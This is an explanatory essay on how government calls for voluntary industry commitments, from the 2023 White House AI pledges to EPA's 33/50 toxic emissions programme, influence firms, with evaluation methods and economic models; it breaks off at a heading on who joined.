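# How government calls for voluntary industry commitments influence firm behaviour

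## What a government call is and how its effect is measured

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden brought seven artificial intelligence (AI) companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised, among other things, to test their systems before release, partly with outside experts, and to develop ways of showing users when content was AI-generated. No American law required them to do this, and Axios, in *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge*, reported that officials could not give a timeline for checking the companies' progress.

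A government call is a public request by a government that named firms, or a whole industry, promise to do something the law does not require. A firm's public promise in response is a voluntary commitment, and the firm is then a signatory. Breaking the commitment carries no legal penalty, but it may damage the signatory's reputation or lead the government to pass the law the firm hoped to avoid. Governments have made such calls since at least the 1980s, and much of the research on them concerns pollution.

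### Laws, contracts, subsidies and unprompted pledges

A government call is harder to distinguish from a negotiated contract than from a law, which binds every firm within its scope. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998) describes hundreds of European agreements whose terms industry and public authorities settled jointly. The authority usually promised to hold off new legislation as long as firms met the target. In the Netherlands, 90 per cent of the agreements in one sample were legally binding, because each firm signed its own contract, or "covenant", and could be liable under it in a civil court. In Germany, 97 per cent were not legally binding, since constitutional law there does not let the government sign such agreements. Instead, industry federations announced a target and ministers acknowledged it at a press conference.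 A German agreement is therefore much closer to an answer to a call, even though the two sides negotiated it first.

Subsidies work by paying firms. In the 1990s, Denmark let some energy-intensive firms pay a lower tax on carbon dioxide if they committed to energy-saving investments, and it offered grants towards the cost. Firms that failed to deliver had to pay back the tax they had saved. A firm that joined was responding at least partly to money, so its conduct is poor evidence of what a request alone can do. Subsidies and calls differ in degree, though, because most calls come with some incentive, such as free technical advice or a mention on a government website. *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2007) even treats government voluntary programmes in general as modest subsidies, which governments use when political opposition rules out stronger regulation.

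Industries also make pledges that no government has requested. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began in Canada in 1984. Its founders wanted to repair the industry's reputation after a series of major accidents, and they feared new legislation. Fear of government action can evidently produce a pledge without a call, but the industry then sets the terms itself and no official expects a response.

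In the older literature, the closest concept to a government call is the "voluntary challenge" described in Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*. This is a broad, open-ended public request that the government does not expect any particular firm to accept. The 2023 White House call was narrower because it concerned companies that officials could list by name, and any company's absence would have been conspicuous.

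### What varies from call to call

One example is Ohio's Tox-Minus Initiative. In September 2007 the state's environmental agency wrote to 100 of Ohio's largest emitters of toxic chemicals, inviting them to join and giving them a month to send a commitment letter. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016) describes the terms. Each plant that joined set its own five-year goal, so some promised a percentage cut, others a cut of a set number of pounds, and others only a change to a process. Participants had to send yearly progress reports. In return, the agency publicised their successes and offered site visits by staff who would not share their findings with its inspectors. The agency stated no consequence for plants that ignored the invitation.

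Other governments have made these choices differently. Some address a few firms by name, while others ask an entire industry. Some set a numerical target. In 1994, Canada challenged firms to cut their discharges of about 30 persistent toxic chemicals by 90 per cent by 2000, though firms could join without accepting the full 90 per cent. Others use wording so general that outsiders struggle to say what would count as keeping the promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had to turn eight broad commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions before it could grade the AI companies.

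Checking what firms do tends to be the weakest part of these programmes. Harrison cites a European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements, of which 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results and 47 did not require any monitoring. Reporting can decline even when it is a condition of joining. All 53 plants in the Ohio programme supplied information for the first progress report, but only 42 did for the next.

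Firms that refuse a government call usually face no formal penalty, but the practical consequences depend on how they expect the government to respond, and governments often hint at this. In its July 2023 fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House announced the companies' commitments and, in the same opening lines, an executive order in preparation and plans to pursue legislation.

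### Four results that people confuse

On the day of an announcement, a government can show little more than that firms have signed. In Ohio, 44 of the 100 invited plants joined, along with nine that the agency had not invited. In *Motivating Without Mandates*, Coglianese and Nash (2016) treat a voluntary programme's effectiveness as depending on how many firms take part and the average effect on each. A count of signatories measures participation but not that average effect.

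It can be hard to tell, even years later, whether signatories then did what they promised. Wang and colleagues scored AI companies on public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that they had kept their commitments to the White House. The average score was 53 per cent. A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing, so the average is probably closer to a lower bound than to an estimate of what the companies did.

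A firm can also keep its promise without changing its plans. By the end of 1998, participants in the Canadian toxics challenge had reported a 67 per cent fall in their discharges. But each plant could choose its own starting year, going back to the late 1980s. According to Harrison, roughly half of the reported fall came before the programme existed, so the call could not have caused it. Some of the rest might have happened anyway, because Canadian law already regulated some of the same chemicals.

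A call's effect can also be measured by changes in the harm that prompted it. Firms may do more of what the government asked without reducing that harm, or may even make it worse. Harrison gives an example from Canada's register of pollutant releases. Between 1993 and 1998, the weight of chemicals that plants released on site fell by 30 per cent, but releases adjusted for the toxicity of each chemical rose by 9 per cent. The register is a compulsory disclosure scheme rather than a call, but an evaluation of a call could miss the harm in the same way.

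### What firms would have done anyway

Most of the arguments are about the third of these results, firms doing more than they would have done without the call. Nobody can observe this directly, because it depends on a counterfactual, what the firms would have done if there had been no call. *Evaluating Environmental Policies* (Bennear and Coglianese, 2004) describes the ideal experiment, which is to watch what happens under a policy, then travel back in time and run the same years again without it. The policy's effect is the difference between the two runs. When the EPA, the US federal environmental regulator, assesses its own voluntary programmes, it looks for changes in behaviour that would not have happened, or not "as widely or as quickly", without them. If a call leads firms to do something three years earlier than they otherwise would have, it has had an effect, but the effect lasts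 only three years.

Researchers cannot observe what signatories would have done without the call, so they compare them with firms that did not sign. But firms choose which group to be in. Suppose that plants whose managers care about pollution are more likely to join a programme. Those plants would probably have been cleaner anyway, and researchers, who cannot observe the managers' attitudes, may credit the programme with what the managers would have done without it. This is a selection effect, a pre-existing difference between signatories and other firms that looks like a result of the call.

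Selection usually makes a programme look more effective than it is, but it can also have the opposite effect. Harrison recounts a dispute over the energy-saving schemes of the 1970s. Some analysts held that the firms and households that joined were those that could save energy most cheaply, so comparing them with non-participants overstated the schemes' effect. Others held that participants joined because they had the most to gain and would have saved less than non-participants without the schemes, so the comparison understated the effect. Harrison finds understatement more plausible where a scheme pays subsidies and excludes those who have already made the investment. A call that offers only recognition attracts firms that have already paid for the investment and want credit for it, so a comparison is more likely to overstate the call's effect.

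Asking firms whether a government call changed their behaviour does not settle the question, because a company that signs to avoid a law has good reason to tell regulators that it would have behaved well anyway.

### Comparing changes

One partial remedy is to compare changes instead of levels. Economists call the method difference-in-differences, and the sum is short:

effect = (signatories after − signatories before) − (others after − others before)

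If signatories were always somewhat cleaner than other firms, that gap appears both before and after the call and cancels out. Events that affect all firms equally, such as a recession, also cancel out. But the method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the call. If signatories were already improving faster, the estimate wrongly includes that difference in the call's effect.

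In a hypothetical case, a government asks an industry to cut its emissions, and firms producing half of those emissions sign. Five years later, signatories have cut their emissions by 40 per cent and other firms by 30 per cent. But based on records from before the call, the signatories were already on course to cut by 8 percentage points more than the others over those five years. That leaves only 2 points of the 10-point difference that signing might explain.

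| | Signatories | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions before the call (tonnes) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Emissions five years later (tonnes) | 600 | 700 |
| Actual cut | 40% | 30% |
| Cut to expect without the call | 38% | 30% |
| Left for the call to explain | at most 2 points | none, by assumption |

A minister could truthfully announce that signatories had cut emissions by 40 per cent. The simple comparison of changes gives an effect of 10 percentage points. Subtracting the signatories' 8-point head start leaves 2 points, or 20 tonnes of the 2,000 the industry initially emitted. The 2 points are an upper limit, because any new tax or rule that happened to fall harder on the signatories during those years would account for some of them.

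All of this depends on the "none" in the last row, the assumption that the call did not affect the other firms. Lyon and Maxwell point out that useful know-how spreads, so after the early phases of even a successful programme it may be impossible to detect any difference between participants and other firms. *Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs with Spillover Effects* (Zhou, Bi and Segerson, 2020) likewise warns that the standard techniques give inaccurate answers when a programme affects firms outside it. Suppose that the call in the example also led the other firms to cut emissions by 5 points more than they otherwise would have, because they copied the signatories' methods or took the request as a warning. Without the call, they would have cut emissions by 25 per cent and the signatories by 33 per cent. The call would then explain 7 points of the signatories' cut and 5 points of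 the others', or 120 tonnes in total, even though the emissions records are the same. The 2 points limit only the call's additional effect on signatories, beyond its effect on the other firms.

Another remedy is to use an instrumental variable, which makes some firms more likely to sign but does not otherwise affect their conduct. For example, a regulator could send invitations to randomly chosen firms.

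Ohio's agency wrote to the biggest polluters rather than a random sample, so Griffiths and colleagues matched each participating plant with a non-participant that had looked about equally likely to join, based on its earlier emissions, inspections and type of business. They then compared how the two groups changed after 2007. They also separated the effect of joining from the effect of receiving the letter. Invited plants, including those that declined to join, cut their air emissions by significantly more pounds than uninvited ones, and participants also cut more pounds than non-participants. Neither the invitation nor joining made a detectable difference when emissions were measured in logarithms, which roughly track percentage changes.

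Their tentative explanation is that plants read the invitation as a warning and reduced their total emissions, whether or not they signed. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that large plants cut more pounds than small ones when all of them cut by a similar percentage. Between 2003 and 2012, average air emissions fell by 69 per cent among participants and by 63 per cent among all the non-participants in the data, whose emissions started at about a quarter of the participants' level. The percentage result deserves more weight, and it gives little sign that the call changed total air emissions. If the warning explanation is right, the invitation cannot serve as an instrumental variable for joining, however randomly an agency sends it, because it also changes the behaviour of plants that never join.

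In Ohio, evaluators could compare hundreds of plants. The White House announced promises from seven leading companies in a new industry, and few other firms were similar enough to compare with them. An evaluator therefore has to rely on what each company was doing before it signed and what other pressures it faced at the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what they did about each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell whether a company changed its behaviour or carried on as before.

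## Why firms that prefer to wait may answer a public request

A company can respond to almost any public request by carrying on as before. A tendency to do so is called a status quo preference. It may come from inertia or from a sensible judgement that waiting is better. A deadline may be enough to overcome inertia, but a firm that benefits from waiting will keep waiting until the benefit shrinks.

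### Why firms stay put

For *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave a questionnaire to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. Each question described a choice facing an individual, a manager or an official. Some students saw a neutral list of options, while others saw the same list with one option described as the status quo. In an investment question, for example, one group was told they had inherited cash and the other that they had inherited shares in a company on the list. Students generally chose an option more often when it was the status quo. From the pooled answers, the researchers calculated that an option chosen by 50 per cent of students from a neutral list would be chosen by about 59 per cent if it were the status quo.

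In some questions, the students ran a company. As head of a consulting firm, they were asked what rent change would persuade them to move between an older building and a newer, better placed one, with the new landlord paying for the move. Students who started in the newer building wanted an average rent cut of 22.4 per cent to leave it, while those who started in the older building valued the same difference at 10.1 per cent. In another question, they leased aircraft for an airline in two successive years and could change the fleet free of charge. When the forecast was for a bad year, 43 per cent of those deciding for the first time chose the large fleet, against 57 per cent of those who had already leased for a good year. The two groups had only 23 and 28 students, so that gap could easily be chance. The general finding has held up fairly well. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a later replication,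 found the bias in three of the four scenarios it repeated.

The experiments did not test firms, since the students were deciding alone and unpaid about imaginary companies. Samuelson and Zeckhauser say their results do not settle how much the bias matters in real decisions, but they expect it to matter more there. A manager may have defended the present policy in front of colleagues, and reversing it can look like admitting a mistake. They cite Lockheed, which kept building an unprofitable airliner in the hope of recovering what it had already spent. Its shares rose 18 per cent the day after it announced the cancellation. Sceptics reply that people with real money at stake learn to correct such errors, and a firm has shareholders and competitors who can punish it for them. The experiments make it plausible that people who run firms favour present practice, but they do not show how strongly.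 They also exclude the costs of changing, which may be the main reason a firm keeps its present practice.

Waiting can be the better decision even for an unbiased manager. Suppose a company could spend 10 this year on a new safety test, and next year the government will require either that test or a different one, with equal probability. If the company acts now, it spends 10 and has a 50% chance of spending another 10, for an average of 15. If it waits, it spends 10. The value of waiting is therefore 5, from which the company should subtract whatever it would gain by having the test a year sooner.

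A firm that moves before its rivals also bears the cost alone, and may have to raise its prices or delay a product while they do neither. It may draw attention to a problem that customers had not noticed, since a company that announces a programme to find defects is admitting that there may be some.

Inside a large company, the change may be nobody's job. The engineers could make it and the sales staff would lose from it, but no manager's targets include it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser note that their questionnaire always spelled out the alternatives, whereas people at work may not notice they have a decision to make.

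Rivals cannot always solve the problem by agreeing among themselves. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact among competitors to delay their products can look like such an agreement even if its purpose is safety. Government involvement does not remove the antitrust risk. In 2019, after four carmakers agreed with California on stricter emissions limits than the federal government was planning, the US Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into them. It closed the case within months without taking action, but few companies would want to face such an investigation.

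### What a request can change

A request that names a company and sets a deadline counters inertia. When a minister writes to a company and asks for an answer by the end of the month, the chief executive has to assign someone to draft one, and that person is now responsible for the decision. The request also changes how refusing feels. Samuelson and Zeckhauser draw on research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people regret a bad outcome more when it follows from something they did than from something they didn't do. A manager who never considered the change has little to regret, but saying no to a public request is an action, and journalists may ask about it.

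A common text can reduce the value of waiting if the text is specific. In the safety test example, suppose the request names the test, and the company now sees a 0.9 probability that any later law will require the same one. Acting now costs 11 on average, so waiting saves 1, down from 5. A request to "take safety seriously" would leave the saving at 5.

The text also lets each firm reply to the government without negotiating with its competitors. That lowers the antitrust risk, but an official's encouragement is no defence for an unlawful agreement. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune from liability for fixing prices, even if officials had known of the scheme and tacitly approved it. Promises to test a product or publish the results therefore carry less antitrust risk than promises to hold products back.

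Some of a company's staff may have wanted the change for years. A request from the head of government gives them an argument that colleagues cannot dismiss as a personal preference, and may also get them a budget. Outsiders rarely see these internal debates, so the effect is hard to measure.

A request does much less to reduce the expense of new equipment or the delay to a product. The firms most likely to respond are therefore those that can make the change with little expense or delay, and many of them would have made it anyway.

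### When each firm waits for the other

Sometimes a firm would gladly make the change if it could count on its rival to do the same. Suppose an industry has two firms, A and B, each deciding whether to sign a commitment. The table shows the payoffs for each outcome, with A's first.

| | B signs | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A signs | 4, 4 | −18, 2 |
| A refuses | 2, −18 | 0, 0 |

Each firm does best if both sign. But a firm that signs alone pays for the change while its rival undercuts it, and ends up with −18. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player wants to cooperate if it is sure the other will too.

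The assurance has to be very strong. If A thinks that B will sign with probability *p*, then:

value of signing = 4*p* − 18(1 − *p*) = 22*p* − 18

value of refusing = 2*p*

Signing is better only if 20*p* is greater than 18, so *p* must be above 0.9. If A thinks B is 80 per cent likely to sign, signing is worth −0.4 and refusing is worth 1.6. A therefore refuses, even though both firms would prefer that both sign.

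Private requests may not be enough to get both firms to sign. Suppose that an official visits each firm separately. A is 95 per cent sure that B received the same request, and 94 per cent sure that B will sign if it did. A therefore puts the chance that B signs at 0.95 × 0.94, or about 89 per cent, which is too low for A, so it refuses. B can make the same calculation about A. Once A realises this, it sees that 94 per cent was too high and lowers its estimate further. Neither firm signs, even though both may want to and the official may have been honest with them.

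The firms lack common knowledge, which is something everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. The political scientist Michael Chwe argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that producing this kind of knowledge is one of the main functions of public ceremonies. *From weddings to football the value of communal activities*, a column on the book, gives the example of a presidential inauguration, where the content of the ceremony matters less than each viewer knowing that everyone else is watching too.

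*The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* reports an experiment on a problem close to the one firms face. Participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner for a larger one, which they received only if the partner made the same choice. More of them took the risk when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to both partners than when a messenger told each of them that the other had also heard. The payoffs were the same in both cases, and only what each participant knew about the other's knowledge differed. However, the participants were individuals playing for small stakes.

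A public signing resembles the loudspeaker because the firms see the same text and guest list, and each knows that the other has seen them. Officials can also remove the risk of signing alone by making each signature count only if both firms sign. Signing then yields 4 if the other firm signs and 0 if it does not, while refusing always yields 0, so a firm cannot lose by signing. An event where everyone signs together works roughly this way. For example, none of the seven AI companies that appeared at the White House in July 2023 had to go first.

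The ceremony cannot show whether a firm will carry out its promise, which is where the −18 comes from. Six months after watching its rival sign, a firm may still suspect that the rival has done nothing. Regular public reports would help ease that suspicion.

Common knowledge also has no effect if a firm gains more by refusing alone than by committing along with its rival. If a lone refuser gets 5 instead of the earlier 2, a firm does better by refusing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 rather than 4 if the rival commits, and 0 rather than −18 if the rival refuses. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms refuse even if they understand each other perfectly. To change their decision, the government has to lower the payoff from refusing.

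### The law that may follow

A government can get firms that prefer to wait to act by threatening to legislate. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, calls future regulation the most obvious pressure on an industry to police itself. Most economic models of voluntary agreements start from this regulatory threat, which is the chance, as firms see it, that a law will follow if they do not act.

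*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) begins with a regulator offering a deal to a single polluter. If they fail to agree, the legislature may impose a law. The firm will accept a deal that costs no more than the cost of the law multiplied by the probability that it is imposed. If the law would cost 30, the firm will accept a deal costing up to 15 when the probability is 0.5, but only up to 6 when it is 0.2. A stronger threat therefore generally leads to a larger cut in pollution, and a strong enough threat may lead to the cut that is best for society, though the model does not guarantee it.

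Segerson and Miceli show that when the government deals with a single firm, some deal always benefits both. It helps that each extra tonne of pollution usually costs more to remove than the last. If there is a 50% chance of a law, agreeing to make half the cut it would require therefore costs the firm less, on average, than waiting, and the two sides can share the saving.

That model fixes the probability of a law, but in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) it depends on what the firms do. Citizens who want a law must first pay to organise, and firms can deter them by improving voluntarily. If a law would be worth 20 to the citizens and a campaign, certain to succeed, would cost them 8, they would gain 12 by campaigning. But if the firms first make improvements worth 13 to the citizens, a law would add only 7, which is less than the campaign would cost.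 The citizens then don't campaign, and the firms avoid paying for the remaining improvements. This differs from the usual way of deterring a competitor, which is to make entry less profitable, because the firms deter the citizens by making them better off.

Maxwell and colleagues also looked at data on toxic chemicals and found that firms cut their releases when the threat of regulation grew. They measured that threat by membership of conservation groups. The finding fits the theory, but membership is an imperfect measure because, in places where more people join such groups, customers and employees may also be pressing firms to clean up, whether or not anyone expects a law.

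When a government calls for voluntary commitments, it asks firms for a promise and suggests that the promise will make a law less likely. Suppose that signing costs a firm 10 and a law would cost it 30. The probability of a law is 0.5 without a deal and 0.1 with one.

cost with a deal = 10 + (0.1 × 30) = 13

cost without a deal = 0.5 × 30 = 15

The firm prefers the deal, but only by 2. If it put the probability of the law without a deal at 0.4, waiting would cost 12 and the firm would prefer to wait. A small change in the political outlook can therefore change the firm's choice, even if the government's request stays the same.

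### Free riding

The 15 is the cost to the firm if there is no deal at all, but one firm's refusal may not prevent a deal. Suppose all the others sign and a single refusal raises the probability of a law only from 0.1 to 0.2. The refuser expects to pay 0.2 × 30, or 6, while signing would cost it 13. It does better as a free rider, gaining from the others' commitments without paying for its own. With these costs, a firm will sign only if its refusal would raise the probability of a law by more than about 0.33.

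A government can announce that it will seek a law unless every firm signs. A refusal then brings the probability of a law back to 0.5, so refusing costs 15 and signing is again cheaper. But this works only if firms believe the threat, and the last of 20 firms knows that a government may well declare success once the other 19 have signed.

Requiring everyone to sign also gives each firm a veto over the terms. In Manzini's *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000), the firm that takes the hardest line on environmental control essentially determines the negotiated outcome. A unanimous pledge may therefore commit firms to little more than the most reluctant one would accept.

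A voluntary agreement can sometimes work even when some firms free-ride. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) describes two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn 100. The government wants total emissions to fall from 20 to 16, and will otherwise impose a tax of 4 per unit. Under the tax, each firm would cut its emissions to 8 and keep 64. If both join a voluntary agreement, each makes the same cut but keeps 96, because it pays no tax. If only one joins, it must cut to 6 to meet the target alone. It keeps 84, still more than under the tax, while the other firm carries on as before and keeps 100.

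Each firm would like the other to do the work. But if one refuses, the other would still rather do the work alone and keep 84 than face the tax and keep 64. In the stable outcome, exactly one firm joins and the target is met. That firm gives up 16, whereas two firms sharing the work would give up only 8 between them.

A call with few signatories has therefore not necessarily failed. However, the model assumes a measurable industry-wide target and a certain penalty if the industry misses it. With a tougher target of 12 units, a lone participant would earn only 36, the same as under the tax needed to reach that target, so mutual refusal also becomes a stable outcome. If a call sets no target, the signatories cannot know how much of the free riders' share they need to make up.

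### Reputation and favour with government

Firms also join programmes when they have little reason to fear a law. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) traces the American climate programmes of the 1990s to the defeat of a proposed energy tax. The Clinton administration proposed the tax in 1993, withdrew it after an alliance of some 1,400 lobby groups campaigned against it, and later that year announced a plan built on subsidies and voluntary programmes. Lyon and Maxwell also interviewed current and former EPA officials, none of whom mentioned threats as important to creating such programmes. The interviews are weak evidence on their own, because officials have little reason to describe their own programmes as threats, but the tax's defeat was public and firms still joined.

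Companies that joined these programmes received modest benefits in return. The health products company Johnson & Johnson joined several and received technical advice, software and case studies of other companies' savings. One programme gave it an account representative at the EPA, and another gave it a database for comparing the running costs of electric motors. Such help may persuade a company to replace its light fittings, but probably not to give up a profitable product.

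Other programmes have offered favours from the regulator. The EPA's National Environmental Performance Track let participants report less often, gave them more flexible air permits and reviewed their water discharge permits more quickly (Innes and Sam, 2008). By contrast, the agency told companies that joining its 1990s toxic emissions programme would bring no relief from enforcement and that refusing would bring no extra scrutiny. A company may doubt such an assurance, especially if the same government buys its products or grants its licences.

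Reputation with customers is another motive. Delmas and Terlaak's *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* lists it with lighter regulation and a head start in developing environmental skills as reasons firms use these agreements. The motive depends on customers noticing, though. Lyon and Maxwell leave environmentally minded consumers out of their model, partly because they think such consumers matter little in many markets, particularly where companies sell to other companies. A call addressed to famous firms by name is more likely to matter to customers, since newspapers can report who refused.

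### What others expect after a promise

Breaking a voluntary commitment carries no penalty of its own, but laws still apply to what companies tell the public. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC, which enforces it, asks whether a claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. This test applies even to claims the company was free not to make.

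The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke their privacy promises. In 2011 it accused Facebook of sharing information that the company had told users they could keep private. Facebook settled without paying a fine and agreed to an order governing its future conduct. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had violated the order. Companies typically receive an order for a first broken promise and a fine if they break that order.

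The wording of a commitment therefore affects its legal risk. "Outside experts test every product before we release it" is a factual claim that can turn out to be false. "We are committed to safety" is so general that a court would probably treat it as ordinary boasting. Making a sincere promise and later changing course is not in itself deception, but a company that abandons the practice and leaves the claim on its website is misleading whoever reads it. Investors may also be able to sue, since American securities law prohibits materially misleading statements to them. A careful company lawyer will therefore prefer vaguer wording, even though it is less useful to a government that wants to check whether firms have kept their word.

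A promise can also affect firms that never made it. If most firms in an industry have promised to run a certain test, an injured customer's lawyer can cite that promise against a firm that skipped the test, as evidence of what a careful firm does.

Legislators can also learn from voluntary commitments what is feasible. Companies that have promised to do something can hardly argue that it is impossible, and a parliament can copy their promise into law. Such a law costs the signatories little, because they already do what it requires, while their free-riding competitors have to catch up. Firms that signed to avoid a law may therefore later want one.

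### When a weak promise replaces a better law

Critics of voluntary commitments worry that a promise may satisfy the firms and the government while leaving the public worse off. This can happen when the promise makes a law less likely. Suppose that a law would prevent 20 units of harm over ten years and has a 0.5 probability of passing without a deal. The expected reduction in harm is then 10 units. If the industry makes a promise that prevents 4 units over the same period and lowers the probability of the law to 0.1, the expected reduction falls to (0.9 × 4) + (0.1 × 20), or 5.6 units. The public is 4.4 units worse off, even if every signatory keeps its word. The promise would have to prevent about 9 units to leave the public no worse off.

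Defenders reply that firms can act on a promise at once, while laws take years. If the law in the example could not take effect until the sixth year, it would prevent harm worth only 10, and without a deal the public could expect 5. A promise that starts immediately would then need to be worth only a little over 4. A promise may also be cheaper to carry out because firms can choose their own methods, although this advantage is smaller when the alternative is a flexible law such as a pollution tax.

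All of this assumes that firms keep their promises. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, points out that a firm may sign only to postpone the law, with no intention of complying. It keeps its promise only if complying costs less than the discounted cost of the later law. Suppose compliance costs 10 and breaking the promise will certainly lead to a law costing 30. A firm that discounts future costs at 20 per cent a year will comply if the law would arrive within six years. If the law would take seven, its discounted cost is only about 8.4, and the firm does better to sign and do nothing.

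Whether a voluntary agreement does better than a law also depends on how good the law would have been. In Glachant's model, the regulator acts in the public interest, but the legislature weakens the law in return for campaign contributions. If firms could be relied on to keep their promises, an agreement would always do better than the weakened law. The polluter saves the cost of lobbying, so it will accept stricter terms than the legislature would have imposed. An earlier version of the model, in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, includes an environmental lobby that competes with the polluters, and the agreement still does better than the law.

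When firms can break their promises, whether a voluntary deal is better than a law depends on how patient the firm is and how much influence lobbyists have. Where lobbyists have little influence, the deal is better if the firm is patient, because the prospect of a strict law leads it to keep its promise. An impatient firm ignores that prospect, so the government should go straight to the law. Where lobbyists have a lot of influence, the deal is better if the firm is impatient, and the government should go straight to the law if the firm is patient.

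Hansen (1997) is more pessimistic and warns that voluntary agreements may raise costs and leave society worse off. In Glachant's summary of a later version of Hansen's model, the regulator is politically biased, while the legislature would have passed a good law. Such a regulator can use an agreement to bypass the legislature. Hansen finds that giving the legislature an effective veto over agreements reduces the danger.

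The two models differ on which part of the government is more open to industry pressure, and the answer varies between countries and even between issues. How likely a law is to pass matters just as much. Accepting a weak promise gives up very little if the legislature is deadlocked, but it could leave everyone except the firms worse off if a strong bill is close to passing.

### Where a request becomes coercion

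A threat can make a request effective but also unlawful. The leading recent American case is the Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed the New York agency that regulates insurers. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in February 2018 and told them her agency would be less interested in unrelated breaches of insurance law if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In April she sent insurers and banks letters encouraging them to review their ties with the NRA, and in a press release she urged them to follow companies that had already cut theirs. Lloyd's publicly cut its ties in May.

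The Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. An official may criticise a group forcefully and try to persuade companies to shun it, but she may not use the power of her office to make them punish or suppress the group's speech, and offering to overlook an offence can be as coercive as threatening to prosecute one.

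American courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by considering the official's tone, the official's authority over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. No single factor is decisive. On their own, Vullo's letters look much like a government call, since they used mild language and went to a whole industry. An appeals court had found them acceptable partly for that reason, but the Supreme Court read them alongside the alleged private offer to Lloyd's and Vullo's power to investigate the companies that received them.

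The ruling concerns speech, so it has little bearing on a request to fit cleaner engines or test a product for defects. It is more relevant to a request that AI developers restrict what their systems write. The case also didn't involve a warning that the legislature might pass a general law, which is the threat in most of the economic models. A minister who gives that warning still has to win a vote, whereas a regulator can open an investigation into a company that refuses. The Court observed that the greater and more direct an official's authority over people, the less free they feel to disregard her. A company's signature on its own regulator's pledge is therefore poor evidence that it was persuaded.

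## The US toxic emissions call of 1991

In February 1991 the EPA asked American companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The campaign, called the 33/50 Program, aimed to bring the national total 33 per cent below its 1988 level by 1992 and 50 per cent below it by 1995. No law required cuts of that size. Plants already had to publish their releases of these chemicals every year, so economists could compare companies that joined with those that did not. They have reached very different conclusions about how much the call achieved.

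### What the EPA asked for

The list included solvents such as toluene, metals such as lead and mercury, and benzene. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the programme in *Toxic Substances* (1994). It reported that the EPA had chosen widely used chemicals that it was also due to regulate under the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. The amendments gave companies extra time to meet the new standards if they made large emissions cuts before the EPA proposed those standards, and cuts made under the 33/50 Program could count. Some companies therefore had a legal reason to join, and all of them knew that the EPA was going to regulate these chemicals.

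The EPA wrote to the chief executives of parent companies. To take part, a company only had to promise to reduce its releases. It could choose its own target, measure progress from 1988 or any later year, and install pollution control devices, even though the EPA hoped it would redesign its processes instead. It did not have to explain how it had made its cuts, because the EPA thought a heavier burden would put companies off.

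Companies faced no penalty for dropping out, and the rewards for taking part were small. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, describe a certificate for joining and another for companies that stopped releasing the chemicals or cut their releases by more than 100 million pounds. The EPA also named participants in its yearly progress reports. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found little evidence that this recognition reached the wider public, and even researchers needed some effort to obtain the list of participants.

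### The public register

Outsiders could check the results in the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register that Congress created in 1986. Two years earlier, poisonous gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed more than 2,500 people, and Americans who lived near chemical plants wanted to know what those plants released. Manufacturers with ten or more employees had to report their yearly releases of about 320 listed chemicals. The duty to report still applies, as the EPA explains in its *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)*.

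The register put companies under pressure before the EPA asked them to cut their releases. The economists Seema Arora and Timothy Cason, who studied the programme while it was running, give examples in *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* (1994). When the chemical company Monsanto learned from the first reports that it was one of the country's largest polluters, it promised to cut its toxic air releases by 90 per cent by the end of 1992. Citizens' groups then paid for a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* that named the ten largest polluters of land, water and air. Companies featured prominently in it quickly approached the EPA with promises of their own. Some of them would probably have cut their releases even without the EPA's 1991 letter.

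The register's figures have limits. Companies estimated their own releases, and GAO noted that they often changed their methods from one year to the next. In an EPA survey of more than 1,200 plants, nearly 70 per cent attributed at least part of the change in their figures to a change in production. A company could also lower its figures by switching to an unlisted chemical that was just as toxic, since the register covered only about 320 of the roughly 70,000 chemicals in commercial use. The programme did not count chemicals that plants sent away for recycling, so a plant could meet its goal without producing less waste. Still, the law required the same reports from participants and non-participants, which makes the register a much better basis for comparison than figures that only volunteers supply.

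### Who joined

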